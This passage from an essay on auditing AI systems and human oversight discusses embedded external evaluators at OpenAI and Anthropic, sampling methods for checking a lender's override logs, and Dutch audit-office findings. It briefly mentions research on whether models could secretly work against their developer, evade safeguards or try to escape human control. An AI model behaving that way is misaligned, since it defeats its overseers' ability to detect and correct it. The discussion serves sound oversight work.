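| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
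| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff; no published results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will also publish some findings |

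Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually candid account of the pilot's limits. Transluce's staff can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce notes that this is not "employee-like" access. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, including information about models that the public version can't discuss.

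Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Suppose the same rule applied at the lender, and a reviewer told an auditor that her manager discourages overrides. The auditor could publish this only if the lender confirmed it or the auditor found other evidence, such as an email or a sudden drop in overrides after a team meeting. Looking for such evidence is good practice anyway, since the reviewer may be mistaken. But a manager who gives these instructions only in conversation leaves no such evidence, and the lender is unlikely to confirm them.

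Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, because by the standards of ISO/IEC 42006, a firm that mainly helps a client's engineers improve their product is a consultant.

### What METR could and could not publish

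The first major test of this kind of access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks. That is nearly 140 working days, compared with ten auditor days for the lender's certificate. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

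METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. For this report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the categories it announced in October. METR had the right to disclose how much was missing, and used it to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Without that table,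 readers might have assumed they were seeing all the evidence.

A British parliamentary committee asked for the complete report, without redactions. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland declined in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She accepted that withholding material makes it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off. The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that some material should stay out of the public domain, but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

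Byrne's request resembles the Digital Services Act's existing rule for platforms, under which regulators automatically receive the parts that the public can't read. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is a voluntary one between private organisations, and the letters mention no duty on Anthropic to give the committee anything.

### Closeness and independence

Evaluators have a strong reason to work inside a company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outsiders used to test a model mainly in its final form, shortly before release, when the developer's own staff may already have used it for months. Testing at the end could not have prevented a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo offers such evaluations and so has an interest in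 this conclusion, but the point about timing is hard to dispute. It also applies to the lender, where an auditor who visits for eight days in October can learn only from the logs how reviewers behaved in a busy week in March.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and depends on access that the company can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. As Gyges points out, accountants would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audited.

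So far, METR seems willing to disagree with a company it reviews. It criticised Anthropic's earlier evidence, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought the models had plausibly crossed a threshold that the company uses as an early warning. Neither disagreement obviously did Anthropic much harm, and nobody knows yet what would happen if METR's findings threatened an important product launch.

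Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners in large banks, but a bank can't tell its regulator to leave. METR needs the company's permission to do its work, so its main power is to tell the public that something is wrong or that the company has shut it out. That power is useful only if the public can understand the complaint and somebody can act on it.

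Auditors can also depend financially on the companies they audit. Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays for this work itself, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Nearly every audit firm depends on its clients in the same way, and pooled funding would suit lenders too. For example, ten lenders could pay into a fund that assigns auditors to them, so that no lender could punish an auditor by hiring a different one.

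Even an independent evaluator with full access may lack a reliable way to measure the risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "auditing" AI developers is premature because companies don't make standard safety claims that can be clearly confirmed or refuted, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Evaluators therefore have to rely on judgment, which makes hiding their evidence more harmful. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told reporters that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

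Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests building each assessment around specific claims by the developer, which the evaluator then tries to verify or refute. The lender's audit firm can work in the same way. The claim "Our reviewers provide effective oversight" is too vague to refute, but an auditor can test the claim "Our reviewers override at least 60% of wrong recommendations and no more than 2% of correct ones", and a second auditor can repeat the test.

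The firm can also keep a list of requests and refusals like Transluce's, which takes very little work. Suppose the auditors asked the lender for 12 months of override logs and received nine, because a software change had deleted the rest. A short table in the report would record the gap and the three months the conclusions don't cover. The lender should agree to this table in the contract, before either side knows what will be in it.

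## Auditing a client's human supervision

An audit firm with a qualified, independent team and an agreement on access still has to decide whether the lender's supervisors are competent in practice. The auditor can test the lender's claim that its reviewers override at least 60% of wrong recommendations and no more than 2% of correct ones. But the lender chose those thresholds itself, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, was still in preparation when AESIA revised its guideline in December 2025. The auditor should therefore first check that a team meeting the lender's thresholds would remove more errors than it adds.

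### Evidence from weakest to strongest

| Evidence | What the auditor can learn | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and training certificates | What the lender intends; who attended which course | Staff may ignore the policy and forget the course |
| Interviews and walk-throughs | Whether supervisors understand their role and can operate the controls | People describe what they ought to do |
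| Logs | What supervisors did in every case | A recorded decision may be right or wrong |
| Re-examination of past cases | How many decisions were right | Auditors make mistakes too, and a sample may contain few errors |
| Observed tests | Whether supervisors catch known errors, and how | People take more care when somebody is watching |
| Outcomes for the people affected | Whether supervision prevented harm | Outcomes take months to appear and have other causes |

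Weak evidence is easy to gather, and it sometimes settles a question. If the lender's policy requires a manager's signature on every override, for example, the auditor already knows that reviewers lack the authority to override decisions on their own.

Interviews are less reliable because clients can be wrong about their own procedures. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO concluded that many employers using such tools were probably relying on solely automated decisions, and that they did not realise this. These employers might well have told an auditor that a person made the decisions.

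In a walk-through, the auditor asks supervisors to perform tasks instead of describing them. The five abilities in Article 14 of the AI Act are a good basis for these tasks. A reviewer could explain what a score of 640 means and override a recommendation in a test file, and the analyst could stop the system in a test environment. A reviewer who can't find the override button fails, even if she can explain automation bias well.

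For an observed test, the auditor could bring ten files for each reviewer, three of them with wrong recommendations. This takes two hours per reviewer, or 12 hours for a team of six. The team would see only 18 wrong recommendations, so catching 11 of them would be consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The auditor learns more from watching the reviewers work than from the score, for example by seeing whether a reviewer opens the payslip before she looks at the recommendation. The lender's own seeded errors provide a larger sample, collected on ordinary working days. The auditor can use those results after checking a sample of the files and their answers.

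Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so outcomes are the most direct measure of it, but also the hardest to interpret. A rise in defaults may come from a recession, and default figures leave out everyone the lender refused. Complaints and requests for reconsideration arrive sooner than defaults. If the lender reverses a third of the refusals that applicants challenge, the auditor should read those files first.

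### How many past cases to read

To re-examine a case, two people with lending experience read the documents as they stood on the day of the decision and apply the lender's credit policy. They shouldn't see the system's recommendation or the reviewer's decision until they have finished, because auditors are also susceptible to automation bias. A third person settles disagreements.

If a share p of all decisions is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants this chance to be 5% or less, which gives

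n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

An auditor who finds no errors in 59 random cases can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of decisions are wrong. Lowering that limit to 1% requires 299 random cases with no errors.

Finding an error in the sample doesn't prove that the error rate is above the limit. At a hit rate of 60% and a false-override rate of 2%, 78 of the lender's 2,000 referral decisions are wrong. That is 3.9%, which is below the 5% limit, yet a sample of 59 would be free of errors only about one time in ten. The auditor can plan for this by choosing a larger sample that allows one error, with 93 cases for the 5% limit or 473 for the 1% limit, but she must choose it before she starts. If she instead reads 299 cases and extends the sample to 473 only when she finds an error, a lender with an error rate of exactly 1% passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

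She should also ask what kind of error it is. A typing slip may be isolated, but if the system read a yearly salary as monthly, it may have done the same in other files, and the lender can search them all for incomes about twelve times the figure on the payslip. The error stays in the count even if the lender corrects it the same afternoon.

These samples measure wrong decisions, so the auditor needs a different one to estimate the two rates. In a typical month she could read all 98 overrides and a random 300 of the 1,902 acceptances. She would expect to find 60 correct overrides, 38 false ones and about six missed errors. From those six she would estimate 38 missed errors in the whole month and a hit rate of about 61%, though the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 40% to 80%. Reading 398 files at 12 minutes each takes about 80 hours, as long as the lender's entire ten-day certification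 audit, so a client that wants these estimates has to pay for them separately.

Rare groups need their own samples. About 400 of the 18,000 automatic decisions concern seasonal workers, so a random sample of 299 contains only about seven of them. Even if all seven decisions are correct, the error rate for seasonal workers could be as high as 35%. To support a 5% limit for this group, the auditor has to draw a separate sample of 59 seasonal workers. If she then calculates an overall error rate, she must weight each group by its real share of applicants, or seasonal workers will count far too much.

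The *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) recommends random sampling for systems that profile people and select some of them. At the lender, the auditor's sample has to include automatic decisions as well as referrals.

### Reading an override log

Before relying on the log, the auditor should find out who can change it. In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), six of nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The auditor should also review log entries from months before the client learned of the audit, because a manager may encourage overrides once the audit date is fixed.

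Suppose the log shows four overrides in 2,000 referrals. If 100 recommendations were wrong, the reviewers caught at most four of them. If the system has improved and almost every recommendation is now right, four may be the correct number. The auditor can usually tell which is the case by re-examining 59 acceptances, because if they include 96 missed errors in total, she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The lender shouldn't take a low number of overrides as evidence that the system is working. *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the Algemene Rekenkamer's (Court of Audit's) full report in Dutch, found that government agencies often made a similar mistake, taking the absence of error messages as a guarantee that an algorithm was working.

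A median review time of 20 seconds suggests that reviewers aren't reading the payslips, unless the clock starts only when they open the decision screen, after reading the documents in another program. The median also doesn't show how long the slower half of the files take. A team that spends 20 seconds on half its files and nearly 24 minutes on the rest averages 12 minutes per file. The auditor therefore needs a record of when reviewers opened each document. If it confirms that the reviews were short, she should re-examine a sample of quick files and a sample of slow ones. If reviewers missed no more errors in the quick files than in the slow ones, they may be good at recognising easy cases.

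Identical written reasons are ambiguous too. If 40 overrides give the reason "income incorrect", reviewers may be pasting a phrase to get past a compulsory field, or the system may have misread 40 salaries. The auditor can open ten of these files and ask the reviewer, without warning, which figure was wrong and where she saw it. If all ten contain the same fault, the reviewers did well to catch it, and the auditor should ask whether anybody told the analyst.

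A high override rate can look like vigilance even when most of the overrides are mistakes. At 15%, reviewers override 300 of 2,000 monthly recommendations, and if only 100 recommendations were wrong, at least 200 of those overrides are mistakes. Alternatively, the system may be much worse than the lender believes. Re-examining 50 random overrides would show which explanation is right, because at most about 17 should be correct if only 100 recommendations were wrong, while most should be correct if the system is much worse than believed.

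The auditor can also compare reviewers if the software assigns files at random. Each of the six reviewers sees about 333 referrals a month and, at the team's usual rate, overrides about 16. Random variation will usually leave that number between 8 and 24. If one reviewer overrides two recommendations and another 35, they are applying different standards. To find out which is right, the auditor must give both the same files with known answers.

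### Skill, time, authority or information

When reviewers miss errors, the easy recommendation is more training, but that repairs only a lack of skill. The auditor can separate the causes by going back to the errors that reviewers missed. Suppose there are 40:

1. She checks whether the necessary document was in the file when the reviewer decided. In 12 cases it wasn't, so the reviewer lacked information.
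2. She asks whether the reviewer noticed the error, and looks for notes or messages that confirm it. In four cases the reviewer had noticed but needed a manager's approval that never came. She lacked authority.
3. She gives the reviewer the other 24 files again, with names and dates changed, among correct ones and with no time limit. The reviewer now catches 16, so she probably lacked time.
4. The reviewer misses the remaining eight again. Here she lacks skill.

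Even a perfect course would help reviewers catch only those eight, raising the hit rate from 60% to 68%. The third step somewhat overstates how much lack of time contributed to the misses, because a reviewer concentrates harder when she knows she is being tested than she does in her normal work. If the log shows that she had 12 minutes for the original file and used three, lack of time was not the problem.

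The Court of Audit's 2022 report includes a case in which staff lacked information that training could not have given them. The Dutch agency for identity data had outsourced the software that assesses passport photos under a contract with no clear agreements about the algorithm. The agency didn't know which variables the software used and could not check whether it still worked as intended.

### A specimen finding

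A finding should let the lender check the auditor's reasoning and act on it. The example below is invented and concerns a month when the lender performed worse than usual.

- Criterion: The lender's oversight standard requires reviewers to override at least 60% of wrong recommendations and gives them 12 minutes per referral.
- Evidence: In March, reviewers overrode 50 of 2,000 recommendations. The auditors re-examined all 50, of which 30 were right, and a random 300 of the 1,950 acceptances, of which ten were wrong. This suggests about 65 missed errors and a hit rate of 32% (likely range 20% to 49%). The false-override rate was about 1%, which is within the standard.
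- Cause: On 1 March the accountable manager moved two of the six reviewers to another desk and raised the daily target from 30 files to 50, or about seven minutes each. In seven of the ten missed errors, the reviewer never opened the payslip. Given 12 minutes in a later test, reviewers caught six of those seven. The other three errors concerned one-off bonuses, and reviewers missed them again.
- Consequence: About 65 applicants received a wrong decision that review should have prevented. A team that just met the standard would have missed about 38.
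- Remedy: By 1 June the lender should restore 12 minutes per referral, train reviewers on one-off bonuses, and reopen the March decisions that reviewers made without opening the payslip. The auditors will repeat the sample on July's referrals.

The evidence supports the criticism because even the top of the range, 49%, is below 60%. If the range had been 45% to 75%, the auditors could have reported only that they could not confirm the claim. The finding about the cause is less certain because it is based on ten errors. An auditor who certifies the lender under ISO/IEC 42001 would have to word the remedy more generally, because a certification body may not act as the client's consultant.

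Without the section on cause, the lender might have sent all six reviewers on a course and kept the target of 50 files a day.

### What national audit offices have found

Public audits of algorithms have so far focused far more on whether organisations control their systems than on whether the people using them make good decisions. The Netherlands Court of Audit has done some of the most detailed work. It normally examines three algorithms in its yearly audit of the government, according to a letter to parliament (Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025).

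In 2022 the Court tested nine algorithms against a framework covering governance, data and models, privacy and IT management. Three, all technically simple, met the requirements, and six did not. The Court had picked algorithms with a large impact and a high risk of misuse, so the results can't be generalised to the whole government. Most of the organisations did not check their algorithms for bias, and they did not routinely have the expertise to do so.

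The Court looked closely at the role of officials in one case, a subsidy for businesses that lost income during the pandemic. The algorithm approved low-risk applications by itself, and the money arrived within five days. It passed high-risk ones to an official with advice on what to check, such as contradictory data. The official read the whole application, could ask for more information, and decided whether to approve it. A person was involved in every refusal.

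This is a sensible design, much like the lender's. But the Court learned about the officials' work from interviews and documents, the two weakest kinds of evidence. It also found that the agency had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received, so nobody could say whether the agency's approvals and refusals were right.

A newer audit ran into the same problem with the Dutch police. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, published in May 2026, examined iTrechter, software that searches data from sensors such as number-plate cameras for patterns of suspicious behaviour. Officers on a motorway team use their expertise to decide which matches to follow up, and a single match isn't enough to justify using police powers. The Court checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them well or partly. But the police did not track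 what matches on this team's profiles led to, so the Court could not establish how many matches officers followed up or how many of those produced a result.

So an organisation can do fairly well on a framework of 48 risks while nobody knows whether its officers choose well. A simple remedy would be to record each match, the officer's choice and what happened next. The Court also told parliament, in the Vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, which can arise when a harmless pattern of behaviour is more common in one group. Without data on outcomes, the officers can't easily tell whether they stop such a group too often.

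Dutch inspectors went further with the probation service, which advises prosecutors and judges. One of its algorithms, OxRec, estimates the risk that a suspect or convicted person will reoffend. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026) reports that someone had swapped formulas in it, so it had never predicted this risk accurately. The inspectors calculated that the service had misjudged the risk in about a quarter of its recommendations. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that the service uses OxRec in some 44,000 cases a year, so the fault may have affected around 11,000 of them.

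According to a letter from the Directoraat-Generaal Straffen en Beschermen (2026), probation officers were supposed to reach a professional judgment first and use OxRec as a "mirror" at the end. But an officer looking at a single case can hardly see that a formula is wrong, and she may even doubt her own sound judgment when the score contradicts it. An auditor can find this kind of fault by recalculating a few scores from the documented formula. This check should be a standard step before anyone blames the supervisors.

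The two sets of findings had different consequences. In 2022 the Dutch government asked the ministries' own information and privacy officers whether the six deficient algorithms could responsibly stay in use, and accepted their assurance that they could. The Court called the responses of the police and the migration department worrying. In February 2026 the probation service paused OxRec. Until it is repaired, officers rely on their professional judgment, which a colleague reviews.

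Other public auditors are at an earlier stage. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) advises audit committees in the British public sector on overseeing AI, but does not audit a particular system. Digital Watch's *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies* reports that the guide recommends human oversight of automated decisions, among other safeguards, and that organisations should plan for problems such as over-reliance on automation. The 2024 risk report found that only a few local audit bodies in Dutch municipalities examined AI, and only sporadically.
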